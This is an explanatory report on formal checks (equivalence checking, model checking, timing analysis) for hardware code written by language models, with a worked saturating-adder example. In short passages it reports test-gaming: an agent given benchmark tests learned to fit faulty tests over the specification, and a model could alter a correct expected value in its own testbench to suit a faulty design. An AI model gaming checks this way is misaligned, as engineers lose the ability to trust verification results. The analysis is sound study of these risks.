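# Equivalence checking, model checking and static timing analysis as verifiers of hardware code written by language models

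## Hardware code and the three checks that judge it

A digital chip is a network of logic gates and storage cells on a piece of silicon. Its designers describe the network in code, and programs turn that code into the shapes that a factory prints. Nobody can patch the gates of a finished chip, so a mistake that reaches the factory can require a new set of masks (the stencils for printing the chip's layers) and a long wait for the next batch. Chip companies therefore put a lot of work into verification, which means showing before manufacture that a design does what they intended. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people on hardware projects, verification took roughly half of project time.

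Programs that prove or refute statements about a circuit by calculation do part of that work. Equivalence checkers compare two designs, model checkers compare a design with stated properties, and static timing analysers check whether signals arrive before the clock ticks. Engineers used such programs decades before language models could write code. The programs follow fixed rules and are not trained on examples. Language models now write hardware code too, so the question is how far these older programs can judge it.

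### From specification to layout

A chip project starts with a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do, how it connects to the rest of the system, and how fast, small and power-efficient it has to be. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps that follow. Engineers refine the specification into RTL (register-transfer level) code, synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist of gates, and physical design turns the netlist into a layout, the drawing that goes to the factory. When a fault turns up late, the engineers have to go back to an earlier step.

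RTL takes its name from the register, a row of storage cells that hold one bit each. A register keeps its value until the clock ticks, then copies its input. The clock is a signal that switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate; at one gigahertz, it ticks once every nanosecond. The logic between registers has no memory, so its outputs depend only on its present inputs. RTL code, usually written in Verilog or SystemVerilog, specifies how each register gets its next value. For example, a simple counter's register becomes 0 at each tick if the reset input is 1, and otherwise increases by one.

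That rule leaves open which gates do the adding. A synthesis program picks them from a library of ready-made cells that the factory can make, and it merges, reorders and deletes logic until the result is fast and small enough. The resulting netlist can be hard to recognise as the original RTL. Physical design then places the cells, spreads the clock signal across the chip and routes the wires. The length of each wire and the delay it adds are known only after this step.

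Engineers mostly look for mistakes by simulation, which Zheng and colleagues say is still the dominant approach. A simulator computes, tick by tick, what every register would hold for a given series of inputs. Another program, the testbench, supplies the inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Engineers write some tests by hand, let the testbench generate others at random within set limits, and use coverage figures to see which parts of the design the tests have exercised.

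### What each check decides

Equivalence checking decides whether two designs give the same outputs for all allowed inputs. It needs both designs, one of which serves as the trusted reference, along with a list of corresponding inputs, outputs and (usually) registers, and any conditions on the inputs. The run ends in a proof, a counterexample (a concrete input sequence on which the outputs differ), or an inconclusive result if the tool runs out of time or memory first. In industry, engineers routinely use it to compare RTL with the netlist synthesized from it. If a language model wrote the RTL, somebody first has to find a reference for the RTL itself.

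Model checking checks whether a stated property holds in every state that a design can reach. It needs the design, its starting state, the properties written as assertions in a formal language, and any conditions assumed about the design's surroundings. An assertion might require that every request receive an answer within four clock ticks. The result is again a proof, a counterexample or inconclusive, though an inconclusive run may still show that no violation occurs within a certain number of ticks from the start. Model checking doesn't need a second design for comparison, but someone must write the assertions.

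Static timing analysis checks whether signals on every constrained path arrive in time for the clock. It needs the netlist, tables of how long each cell takes to switch, wire delays (estimated at first, later taken from the layout), and a constraints file with the clock period and any timing exceptions. For each path, the tool reports the slack, which is the margin by which the signal meets its deadline. Negative slack means a violation. The tool adds up delays and does no open-ended search, so it seldom runs out of time, whereas the other two checks can. It gives no result for a path without a constraint.

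The checks depend on one another. An equivalence checker or model checker ordinarily treats a clock tick as an instant at which all logic has settled and every register copies its input. Timing analysis checks whether the logic really settles in time. It does not check what the logic computes, so a block that subtracts where it should add can still pass.

### Samples and proofs

A circuit that compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs 1 when they are equal has $2^{64}$ possible input pairs, about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. If the circuit is broken and always outputs 0, a test of a million random pairs will almost certainly miss the fault, because it has only about one chance in 4,300 of including an equal pair. An engineer who knows what the circuit is for will add an equal pair by hand and find the fault at once, but hand-picked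 tests can miss cases that nobody thought of. This problem grows with the number of registers, because registers make the output depend on earlier inputs as well as current ones.

A formal tool instead represents each input bit by a variable and builds a Boolean formula that is true exactly when the circuit gives a wrong output. A SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the circuit is correct for all $2^{64}$ pairs. The solver doesn't have to check the pairs one at a time, because one step of reasoning often settles many cases at once. For example, when the top bit of one number is 0 and that of the other is 1, the numbers differ whatever the remaining 62 bits are, which settles $2^{62}$ pairs.

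Some circuits are harder to check. Multipliers are notoriously hard for SAT solvers, and the number of states that a model checker has to consider can grow very quickly as registers are added. These problems cause inconclusive results. A proof also covers only the allowed inputs. If an engineer adds the assumption that an input never exceeds 1,000, the proof doesn't cover larger values.

Tests of language models on hardware code use both simulation and equivalence checking. *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 models on two sets of tasks. In VerilogEval, which has 156 tasks, a design passes if its simulated outputs match those of a reference solution on a fixed list of inputs. In VeriThoughts, the open-source tool Yosys has to prove the design equivalent to a trusted one. The paper treats equivalence as the stronger notion of correctness but notes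 that checking it takes more computation and requires a trusted design. Benchmarks supply that design, but an engineer who asks a model for a new block often won't have one.

Another language model could also judge whether the code is correct. *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows* (Hertz, 2026) says that training pushes a language model towards plausible output, with correctness as a by-product, whereas a timing analyser or a circuit simulator calculates from an existing design and gives the same answer on every run. This repeatability probably matters less than how the checker reaches its verdict, since a program can be wrong in the same way every time. A checker's proof follows from the design by rules that people can inspect, and anyone can replay its counterexample in a simulator and see the output go wrong. A comment such as "overflow case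 already proved" might sway a language model, but a checker ignores comments, apart from a few that serve as instructions to tools. Researchers have also measured the error rates of language models as judges, and a judge trained much like the generator may well share its blind spots.

The language model does have one advantage, which is that it can read the English specification and detect that the code does not implement a paragraph of it. A checker has only the reference, assertions and constraints it is given to represent what the designers intended. Zheng and colleagues therefore warn that acceptance by a tool does not by itself establish correctness, since a design, or a proof about it, can pass every available check and still miss part of what the designers wanted.

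### Generators in use in late 2026

AI is widely used around chip design, but the best survey does not measure how much RTL language models write. In *AI in Functional Verification*, Siemens EDA, which sells AI verification tools, reports that 82.8% of the same 604 participants use AI or machine learning in verification beyond the pilot stage, and 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The definition is loose enough to include older machine-learning and optimisation methods. The leading uses are debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage, so these figures reflect the use of AI to check designs more than to write them.

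*The 2026 Functional Verification Study* from Siemens reports that only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects said their first manufactured version succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. Its author, Harry Foster, points to growing complexity in software, security and power, but says that no particular cause can be identified from the data. The drop is therefore not evidence for or against generated code.

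The three large suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software all announced agents in 2026, meaning language models that plan a task and run tools to do it. In February Cadence (2026) launched ChipStack, which writes designs and testbenches from specifications, and named Altera, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent among its early users. Tenstorrent tried it for three months on three blocks and reported that verification time fell by up to a factor of four. I-Connect007 reported that a June extension runs its checks in Cadence's existing simulator, Xcelium, and formal tool, Jasper.

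In July Synopsys (2026) presented an agent that plans the verification of a chip and directs other agents and tools until the tests reach their coverage goal. The company says the agent reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster, but describes the baseline only as traditional workflows without its agents. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026), by an analyst whose firm works with technology companies, lists audited baselines and named customers among the things still to watch for. Customers were evaluating the agent in July. By late September Synopsys was aiming to make a platform of seven specialised agents generally available before the end of the year, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026). Siemens (2026) uses checking as its selling point, and promises that agents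 in future releases will keep validating their decisions against its deterministic engines.

These products therefore rely for their verdicts on programs that the companies already sold. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) sums this up: "The new AI agents all answer to older tools." The multi-year agreement that Synopsys and OpenAI announced on 30 September, for a chip-design model called GPT-Synopsys, divides the work in the same way (Synopsys, 2026). The Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* that agents will run Synopsys's tools, interpret the results, change the design and repeat, and that engineers will review the output.

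This arrangement is more reassuring for some checks than for others. An agent has no say in the standard when a timing analyser measures its netlist against a clock period that the engineers fixed. But if the agent writes both the design and the testbench, the simulator checks the design using the agent's own tests. ChipStack and the Synopsys agent both produce test plans, so using an older tool does not by itself make the verdict independent of the generator.

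Benchmark scores for hardware generators vary widely. In October Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released a deliberately difficult benchmark on which the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*, while agents reached 100% on other hardware benchmarks the same year. Generators have also moved beyond small blocks. In November a startup presented Frostbite, a new processor architecture designed by its AI agents. In tests before manufacture, it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple in-order processor, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning, according to Downing (2026), *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*.

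### A small adder, and three assumptions

A processor is too large to follow through every check by hand, so the running example from here on is a block that takes one line to define. It has two 16-bit inputs, $a$ and $b$, each a whole number from 0 to 65,535, and a one-bit carry-in $c$. Its output is

$$s = \min(a + b + c,\ 2^{16} - 1).$$

This 16-bit adder stays at its maximum when the sum is too large, so 40,000 plus 30,000 gives 65,535. Engineers call it a saturating adder. An ordinary adder wraps around instead, so 65,535 plus 1 gives 0. Engineers use saturating adders for sound and images, where wrapping around would turn a very bright pixel black. The logic sits between input registers and an output register. The input registers copy $a$, $b$ and $c$ at one clock tick, the logic computes $s$ during the following clock period, and the output register copies the result at the next tick.

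Suppose a language model writes the RTL for this adder and all three tools pass it. Accepting the design on that basis requires three assumptions. The first is that the specification is complete, meaning that the reference, the assertions and the timing constraints together express everything the designers want from the block. The second is that the tools are trustworthy, meaning that a reported proof is valid and the data behind it are correct. Hertz describes how a wrong entry in a library of cell delays can lead a timing analyser to pass a chip that will fail to meet its clock period once manufactured. The third is that coverage is sufficient, meaning that no behaviour or path that matters was left unchecked because of an input assumption, a timing exception, a missing assertion or a run that ended without a verdict.

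## Choosing what the generated design is compared with

A proof of equivalence is only as useful as the reference the design is compared with. For the saturating adder, the formula above could serve as the reference, but in practice a language model usually gets a request in English. The request "write a 16-bit saturating adder with a carry-in", for example, has two reasonable readings.

The formula treats the 16 bits as a whole number from 0 to 65,535. Hardware also uses the same bits for signed numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, with the patterns from 32,768 upwards standing for negative values, so that the bits for 40,000 can also mean −25,536. A signed saturating adder stops at both ends of its range:

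$$s = \max(-2^{15},\ \min(a + b + c,\ 2^{15} - 1)).$$

Given the bits for 40,000 and 30,000, the unsigned adder outputs 65,535 and the signed one outputs 4,464. The two adders differ on about five-eighths of all inputs, but they agree whenever $a$ and $b$ are both below 16,384, so tests with small numbers won't distinguish them. If the engineer wants to add brightness values, which are unsigned, but both the reference and the generated design are signed, the checker correctly proves the two designs equivalent for all $2^{33}$ input combinations, even though a pixel that should be very bright comes out nearly black.

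Defects in a specification can make a language model produce many more incorrect designs. In *VClare*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to spoil the specifications of the 156 VerilogEval tasks by adding a contradiction, omitting information (such as how to handle overflow) or making the wording vague. The share of designs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash that passed the original tests fell from 81.8% to 39.2%. The researchers then let the model look for the defect and edit the text, while an engineer only confirmed which of two conflicting statements to trust. This raised the pass rate on contradictory specifications from 33.5% to 55.6%, but lowered it on vague and incomplete ones because the text didn't contain the missing information. The researchers planted these defects, so the figures don't show how common such defects are in real specifications.

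The finished code seldom shows that the generator had to guess. Kong (2026), in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, points out that the model's interpretation stays implicit and every misreading goes silently into the Verilog. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) adds that repairing one generated design cannot settle what an underspecified text means. That meaning has to come from a reference outside the design.

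### The version before an edit

Equivalence checking works best when the designers already have a circuit and want another that behaves the same but is smaller, faster or uses less power. The old version serves as the reference. It defines the expected behavior in every corner case, including those nobody wrote down, and engineers have usually simulated it at length or even shipped it. The two versions also tend to share much of their structure, which makes equivalence easier to prove.

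One example from 2025 is AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that has Gemini models propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well. Google's engineers gave it the Verilog for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of a TPU, the company's AI chip, and asked it to reduce area and power without changing the circuit's function. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that it was correct, and Google put it into an upcoming chip. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was using the agent as a regular tool in TPU design by May 2026, and one of the agent's circuits, which chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive, had gone into next-generation TPU silicon.

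Google required the TPU rewrite to pass "robust verification methods" but did not say whether these included equivalence checking. An equivalence checker can settle whether this kind of rewrite is correct without anyone interpreting a specification, because it checks whether the old and new circuits give the same outputs for all allowed inputs.

A bit may be unnecessary because it never affects any output, or only because the surrounding circuit never sends certain values. In the second case, the restriction to "allowed" inputs is an assumption that someone has to state and justify. Google reported that its synthesis tools later found the same saving independently, which suggests that the tools could derive the redundancy from the code without such an assumption.

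An old version has drawbacks as a reference too. A rewrite has to reproduce the old version's bugs to pass the check. If the current adder loses the carry when both inputs are at their maximum, a rewrite that fixes this will fail. The old version also can't be used to check behaviour that an edit is meant to change. If an engineer asks for a signed mode in the unsigned adder, the checker can hold the new mode input at "unsigned" and prove that the unsigned behaviour is unchanged, but the signed mode needs a different reference.

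### A trusted design in RTL

A new block seldom has a trusted RTL design to compare against outside benchmarks, and even benchmark references can be wrong. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) audits the 236 problems of three public suites, in which a reference design or expected values written into the tests define the right answer. It finds defects that affect the verdict in 26 problems. In nine, the problem text and the tests contradict each other. In another nine, the tests are unreliable, and some reject even the reference design. In the remaining eight, the text is ambiguous but the tests accept only one reading.

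A generator that gets feedback from a wrong reference can learn to match it. Li, Mandell and Pan ran MAGE, a system of language-model agents that debug a design with tests, on two Gemini models. Giving MAGE access to the benchmark's tests raised the number of contradictory problems it passed, out of nine, from zero to six with one model and from one to eight with the other. A design could pass these problems only by departing from the text, so the higher scores meant that MAGE followed the specification less closely.

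NVIDIA's CVDP, a harder benchmark, went through more filtering. According to *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), about 35 hardware engineers wrote its problems, and 783 of 1,313 passed quality checks, including checks for ambiguity and consistency. Its makers warn that errors may remain. They also keep the reference designs out of the public release, as *GateTruth* (2026) notes, so that models cannot train on them. Outsiders therefore cannot check equivalence against the reference designs and have to rely on the tests.

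### An executable C model

Chip architects often write a C or C++ model of a block before anyone writes the RTL. Unlike an English specification, the model gives a definite output for each input, and engineers can run real workloads on it. It is also usually shorter than the RTL. Commercial tools can compare these models with RTL, and chip companies already use such tools to check arithmetic blocks.

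*FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator built around such models. A compiler's analysis splits the C program into functions. A language model then writes RTL for each function, beginning with those that depend on no others, and the academic tool hw-cbmc compares each piece with its C function. If it finds a difference, a model uses the counterexample to patch the RTL, for up to 20 rounds.

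The test designs were floating-point units, which handle numbers with fractions over a wide range. Some came from Berkeley SoftFloat, an established C library, and the rest implement HiFloat8, an 8-bit format used in Ascend AI chips. The researchers ran the system 20 times on each module. The module that subtracts magnitudes had the lowest first-attempt success rate, 5%, but reached 95% after repairs. A HiFloat8 adder with registers had the lowest final success rate, 70%. Without counterexamples, success on one module fell from 95% to 55%. A complete 16-bit floating-point adder came to about 1,130 lines of RTL, much longer than typical benchmark tasks. When the system treated the C code as plain text and generated the whole adder at once, it never produced a correct one.

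These results show that equivalence checking against C can guide a language model through fairly large arithmetic blocks, but they don't test the C models themselves. The researchers wrote the HiFloat8 models by hand. Because the generator works from the C code, it would carry a mistake there into the RTL, and the check would still pass. C also has no clock, so in FormalRTL a language model decides how many clock cycles the RTL should take. It also writes the harness, a file that feeds both sides the same inputs and lists the outputs that must match. If the harness leaves out an output, the check won't cover it even when the C model is perfect, so somebody should review the harness as carefully as the C model.

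Language models can also write the software model, but that model then needs checking too. *ChipBench* (2026) has them write reference models in Python and two hardware-oriented uses of C++, and compares the results with trusted Verilog. It also reports running its tools on 10,000 Verilog designs from a training set, which produced 2,206 Python models that it describes as high-quality. An engineer designing a new block can't filter out bad models this way, because the block has no trusted Verilog yet.

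### A formal description translated from the text

A language model can also translate the English request into a formal description and prove that the circuit matches it. Assertions are partial formal descriptions because they cover only some of the behaviour. A formal description can be much shorter than the circuit. An engineer can see at once from $\min(a+b+c,\ 65535)$ that the adder is unsigned, but might need a while to work that out from a page of Verilog.

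*CKTFORMALIZER* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every proof. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes the circuit in Lean, and a compiler turns it into SystemVerilog. In a pilot on 30 VerilogEval tasks, the model wrote the circuit, the formal specification and the proof that they match. The kernel accepted 16 of the 30 proofs when the model had to write all three in a single attempt, and 19 when it could see after each step what remained to be proved.

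These 19 proofs show that the circuits match their specifications, but the same model wrote both. A model that takes "saturating" to mean signed will write a signed formula and a signed circuit, along with a valid proof that they match. Xiong and colleagues state that an accepted proof doesn't establish that the specification captures the request. They also haven't proved that the compiler from Lean to SystemVerilog preserves behaviour, so they test the emitted RTL separately.

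The formal language may also be unable to express a requirement. CktFormalizer's model of circuits does not formally define an asynchronous reset, which clears a register without waiting for the clock tick. One benchmark task required eight registers with such a reset, and the generated RTL gave wrong outputs in 44 of 436 test samples.

Li, Mandell and Pan take more precautions with the translation. Their system writes a contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and checks that the clauses are consistent and that every output is constrained. A language model then translates the contract back into English and compares the result with the request. Each clause also points to the sentence it formalises, so an engineer can review the contract before the design begins. The model then proposes design steps, and the system applies only those that Dafny can prove correct.

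With the two Gemini models, this method passed the tests on 202 and 201 of the 210 sound problems, about as many as the models passed alone. None of its designs passed the tests on a contradictory problem, which is the right result if they followed the text. The researchers list the engineer's review of the contract as a limitation of the method, because no proof can replace it.

### Testing the text by rebuilding the circuit

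Many companies have the opposite problem, working RTL with an outdated or missing specification. *SpecLoop* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the RTL as the reference and tests the specification against it. A language model reads the circuit and writes a specification. The model then rebuilds the circuit from the specification alone, and an equivalence checker compares the result with the original. If they differ, the counterexample goes back to the specification-writing step but not to the rebuilding step, because it would reveal details of the original that the specification should contain.

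In one example, the original design is a counter that runs from 0 to 999 and has a synchronous reset, which takes effect only on a clock tick. The model's first specification described the reset as asynchronous, so the rebuilt counter reset too early. The checker found a moment when one counter held 0 and the other held 10. The model corrected the specification, and the next rebuilt counter passed.

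The researchers scored the final specifications by having GPT-5 Codex rebuild each circuit and running the benchmark's tests on it. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on VerilogEval, the loop raised the score from 86.5% to 94.0%. The gains were uneven on RTLLM, which has larger designs, and one of the six models scored the same there as without the loop.

A successful rebuild means that the specification held enough information for the model that read it. In the loop, the same model also wrote the specification, so it can fill in missing details with its own assumptions. If the model always takes "saturating" to mean unsigned, a specification that omits "unsigned" will pass and may later mislead another reader.

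### Agreement among designs by different models

An engineer who has no trusted design, C model or reviewed contract can ask several language models for the same block and see whether their designs converge. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NoTB* with one 2025 model from each of four families: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each model wrote five designs for each of 78 CVDP tasks. The researchers dropped eight tasks, mostly because tools could not process the designs, which left 70.

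Cadence's JasperGold then compared the designs in pairs, and the method grouped two designs only if a chain of proofs connected them. Inconclusive results did not count as links. For each task, the method picked the largest group and counted the families in it. "Four-family agreement" means that this group contains at least one of the five designs from every family, though the other designs may differ. Alvanaki and colleagues counted a group as correct if all of its designs passed CVDP's tests.

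| Families in the largest group | Tasks accepted | Right | Share right | Share of the 70 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 | 95% | 27% |
| At least three | 23 | 20 | 87% | 33% |
| At least two | 34 | 29 | 85% | 49% |
| Any number | 70 | 44 | 63% | 100% |

Agreement is clearly informative, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 19 runs from 75% to 99%. Subtracting the rows shows that groups with exactly three families were right on two of four tasks and groups with exactly two on nine of eleven, so there is little evidence that accuracy rises steadily with each extra family. The tasks on which all four families agree are also probably the easier ones. For the other 73% of tasks, the engineer still needs something to compare the design with.

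The researchers compared this with an older method, which groups designs by their simulated outputs on tests written by a language model. Using the same designs, they varied only which model wrote the tests. Four-family groups were right 43% of the time with Claude's tests and 84% of the time with tests by Gemini or GPT-OSS. For a data encoder, Claude's tests missed the inputs that would have exposed faults in four designs, so the method grouped those designs with sixteen good ones.

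The 43% looks somewhat worse than it is, because one faulty design makes the whole group count as wrong. An engineer who picked a design at random from the encoder group would have had an 80% chance of getting a good one, but no way of knowing that the group was mixed. Members of a proved group all pass or fail together.

Language models did worse as judges. Each of the four models read the specification and a design and predicted whether the design was correct. Between 56% and 60% of each model's designs were correct. Gemini accepted 29% of the faulty designs overall, but this varied from 10.5% for those by Qwen to 48% for those by GPT-OSS. Claude accepted only 3% of the faulty designs but recognised just 14% of the correct ones. These are percentages of single designs and the table gives percentages of tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. Newer models may also be better judges.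 The dependence on which model wrote the code is still a problem, because more faulty designs will be accepted from a generator whose mistakes look convincing.

Alvanaki and colleagues do not identify the one task on which all four families agreed but failed the tests. They did repeat the analysis with each family left out in turn, accepting a task when the other three agreed. Errors remained when they left out Claude, Gemini or GPT-OSS, but when they left out Qwen, every accepted group was correct. The other three families' designs had not changed, so the faulty group must have either stopped being the largest or split because a Qwen design had linked its members. In both cases, the wrong behaviour had less support than agreement among all four families would suggest.

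The benchmark itself may be at fault. If the natural reading of a CVDP task's text differs from what its tests require, four models that follow the text will agree with each other and fail the tests. Li, Mandell and Pan found problems of this sort in three other suites. An engineer who read the task could quickly tell whether this had happened.

### When the reference and the design are wrong together

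An equivalence check misses an error only if the reference and the design both contain it. Suppose a request has two readings and each author picks the wrong one 10% of the time. If they choose independently, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so the check passes in 82% of cases and about 1.2% of those passes are wrong. If one author's reading determines the other's, the check catches no misreadings, however rigorous the proof. It always passes, and 10% of the passes are wrong.

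Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one data set, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed. It also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored below the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

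These studies probably overstate the risk for hardware. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a circuit can be wrong in many ways, and two faulty circuits count as equivalent only if they produce the same outputs for every input. NoTB offers more direct evidence, since the largest group was wrong on 26 of its 70 tasks. On 21 of those, the group contained designs from a single family, so different families agreed on a wrong design in the other five.

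The kind of error matters more than these averages. Random slips, such as a swapped wire, rarely coincide, but misreadings easily can, because an ambiguous phrase has only two or three plausible meanings and models trained on similar text are likely to prefer the same one. Some coding errors are also easy to make in more than one language. In both C and Verilog, for example, a programmer might store $a+b+c$ in a 16-bit variable and then test whether it exceeds 65,535. The test can never succeed, so the adder wraps around instead of saturating. If a C model and an RTL design both contain this mistake, an equivalence check between them won't reveal it.

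Errors in the reference and the generated design are closest to independent when the reference existed before the request, when its author worked from a different source (such as a published standard rather than the same prompt), and when the generator never sees it. An old version of the circuit meets the first condition, but a generator that rewrites it has to read it. This does little harm because the designers want to keep the old behaviour. SoftFloat is also older than the request, and its author worked from a public standard for floating-point arithmetic. A C model or Lean specification that the generator wrote for the same request meets none of the conditions.

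If one model writes both the design and the reference it is compared with, the comparison still catches some mistakes. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a model that wrote a design and its testbench but got an expected value in the testbench wrong. The correct design failed, a false alarm, until the model fixed the value. But a model could also change a correct expected value to suit a faulty design, and if the design and the reference rest on the same misreading, the comparison will not reveal it.

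Disagreement between generated designs is useful before anyone has a trusted reference, because it shows where the text is unclear. Li, Mandell and Pan asked for five deliberately varied designs for each ambiguous problem, and every set included at least two that behaved differently from each other. *SpecLens* (2026) automates this comparison and derives extra constraints from the original text wherever the designs differ. This can reveal a detail that the model overlooked, but if the text doesn't settle the point, the new constraint is another guess.

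A person who knows the intent can settle it. Zhao and colleagues grouped designs by simulated behaviour and showed an engineer one test on which the two leading groups differed. With DeepSeek on the vague VerilogEval specifications, choosing by agreement alone raised the pass rate only from 33.7% to 34.2%, while using the engineer's answer raised it to 41.3%. For the adder, the question would be whether 40,000 plus 30,000 should give 65,535 or 4,464. An equivalence checker can find such a test automatically, since its counterexample is an input on which two candidate designs differ. It can't expose a misreading that every model shares, so it is worth having the engineer write down the expected results for a few extreme inputs before any model sees the request.

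## Running an equivalence check

Suppose the engineer wants the unsigned adder and has a trusted RTL reference for it. The reference adds $a$, $b$ and $c$ into 17 bits, enough for any sum, and outputs 65,535 whenever the top bit is 1. The language model's design keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the sum. If that 16-bit result is smaller than $a$, the design treats the sum as an overflow and outputs 65,535.

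Programmers often detect overflow this way, and it always works for an adder without a carry-in. When the sum wraps around, the result is $a$ plus at most 65,535, minus 65,536, so it must be smaller than $a$. With a carry-in, the amount added to $a$ can reach 65,536. If $b$ is 65,535 and $c$ is 1, the 16-bit result equals $a$, so the comparison doesn't detect the overflow and the design outputs $a$. That is wrong for every $a$ except 65,535, so the design fails on 65,535 of the $2^{33}$ input combinations, or about one in 131,000.

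Ten thousand random tests would catch this fault with a probability of about 7%. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) describes an automatic testbench that compares a register-free design with its reference on 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs. Those 100,000 tests would still miss the fault about 47% of the time, and a 99% chance of finding it takes about 600,000 tests. The most obvious hand-written corner case, with both numbers and the carry-in at their maximum, would also miss it because the faulty design gives the right answer there.

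### From two designs to one formula

An equivalence checker first reads both designs and translates each into gates and registers. It then has to match the inputs, outputs and registers of one design to those of the other. *Formal Equivalence Checking*, a set of course notes by Feng and Abraham (2021), calls these key points. Inputs and outputs usually match by name. Registers can be harder to match because one design may store the inverse of a bit that the other stores directly, or keep two copies of it, and the engineer may have to tell the tool about the difference.

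If every register in one design has a counterpart in the other, the checker needs to consider only one clock cycle. It treats the current values of two matching registers as one shared input and compares the values they will receive at the next tick. If matching registers start out equal and always receive equal values, they stay equal. This is called combinational equivalence checking because it compares only the memoryless logic between registers. A mistaken match normally makes the check fail, since the tool also compares the values the two registers receive. Such a mistake wastes the engineer's time but doesn't let a fault through, as long as the starting values agree.

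The two adders have the same input and output registers, so only the logic that computes $s$ needs comparing. The tool builds a miter, which feeds both versions the same $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $r_i$ is bit $i$ of the reference's output and $g_i$ is the same bit of the generated design's output, the miter computes

$$M = (r_0 \oplus g_0) \lor (r_1 \oplus g_1) \lor \dots \lor (r_{15} \oplus g_{15}).$$

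The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when its two inputs differ, and $\lor$ means "or". $M$ is therefore 1 exactly when at least one output bit differs. The designs are equivalent if no input makes $M$ equal to 1. If the engineer has restricted the inputs with an assumption $A$, the tool looks for an input that makes both $M$ and $A$ true.

SAT solvers want a list of clauses, each of which is a set of alternatives with at least one true member. To produce them, the tool gives every wire in the miter its own variable and translates the gates one by one. An AND gate with inputs $x$ and $y$ and output $z$ becomes three clauses, where $\lnot$ means "not":

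$$(\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor z)\ \land\ (x \lor \lnot z)\ \land\ (y \lor \lnot z).$$

The first clause rules out an output of 0 when both inputs are 1. The other two rule out an output of 1 when either input is 0. Together they allow only the four combinations of inputs and output that match an AND gate. An exclusive-or gate takes four clauses, so the list grows in proportion to the number of gates, even though the number of possible inputs doubles with each added input bit. One last clause requires $M$ to be 1.

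The solver then guesses a value for some variable and works out what follows. If it sets the AND gate's output $z$ to 1, for example, the last two clauses force $x$ and $y$ to be 1, which may force other values. When two clauses force opposite values for the same variable, the solver identifies which guesses caused the conflict, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and undoes one or more guesses. Each added clause can exclude an enormous number of inputs. The run ends when every variable has a value and no clause is violated, or when the clauses contradict each other without any guesses.

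### Reading the result

An inconclusive run should not count as a pass. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTLREX* that WolFEx, an earlier tool for recovering RTL from netlists, could return a positive result when it had merely found no counterexample in the time allowed. A script that checks a tool's output only for the word "counterexample" has the same flaw.

For the faulty adder, the solver finds values for all the variables, such as $a = 0$, $b = 65{,}535$ and $c = 1$, for which the reference outputs 65,535 and the generated design outputs 0. Feng and Abraham suggest looking for patterns in the values that cause a failure. If the engineer forbids this input and runs the solver again, it will return another value of $a$ with the same $b$ and $c$, which indicates that the fault involves the carry.

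One repair is to keep the comparison but also output 65,535 when $c$ is 1 and the 16-bit sum equals $a$. That happens only when $b$ is 65,535, so the new condition covers exactly the missing cases. The solver then finds no input that makes $M$ equal to 1, so the adder is correct for all $2^{33}$ combinations. A language model might instead add an exception for the one input in the counterexample. The next check would fail too, because 65,534 wrong inputs remain.

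Exhaustive simulation can also verify an adder this small. At a million inputs per second, a simulator could try every combination in less than two and a half hours. Tang and colleagues tried every combination for 100 functions with 8 to 16 input bits, a total of about 4.5 million. Exhaustive simulation is as conclusive as a SAT proof, but it is practical only for small blocks.

### Proving internal signals equal first

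Giving the whole miter to a SAT solver at once works for small circuits. For larger ones, tools exploit the overlap between the two designs, which usually compute many of the same intermediate values. Both adders, for instance, compute the same lowest 16 bits of the sum. The tool simulates both designs on some random inputs and records which internal wires agree on all of them. It then uses the solver to try to prove each candidate pair equal, starting near the inputs, and merges each proved pair into one wire, which makes the remaining problem smaller.

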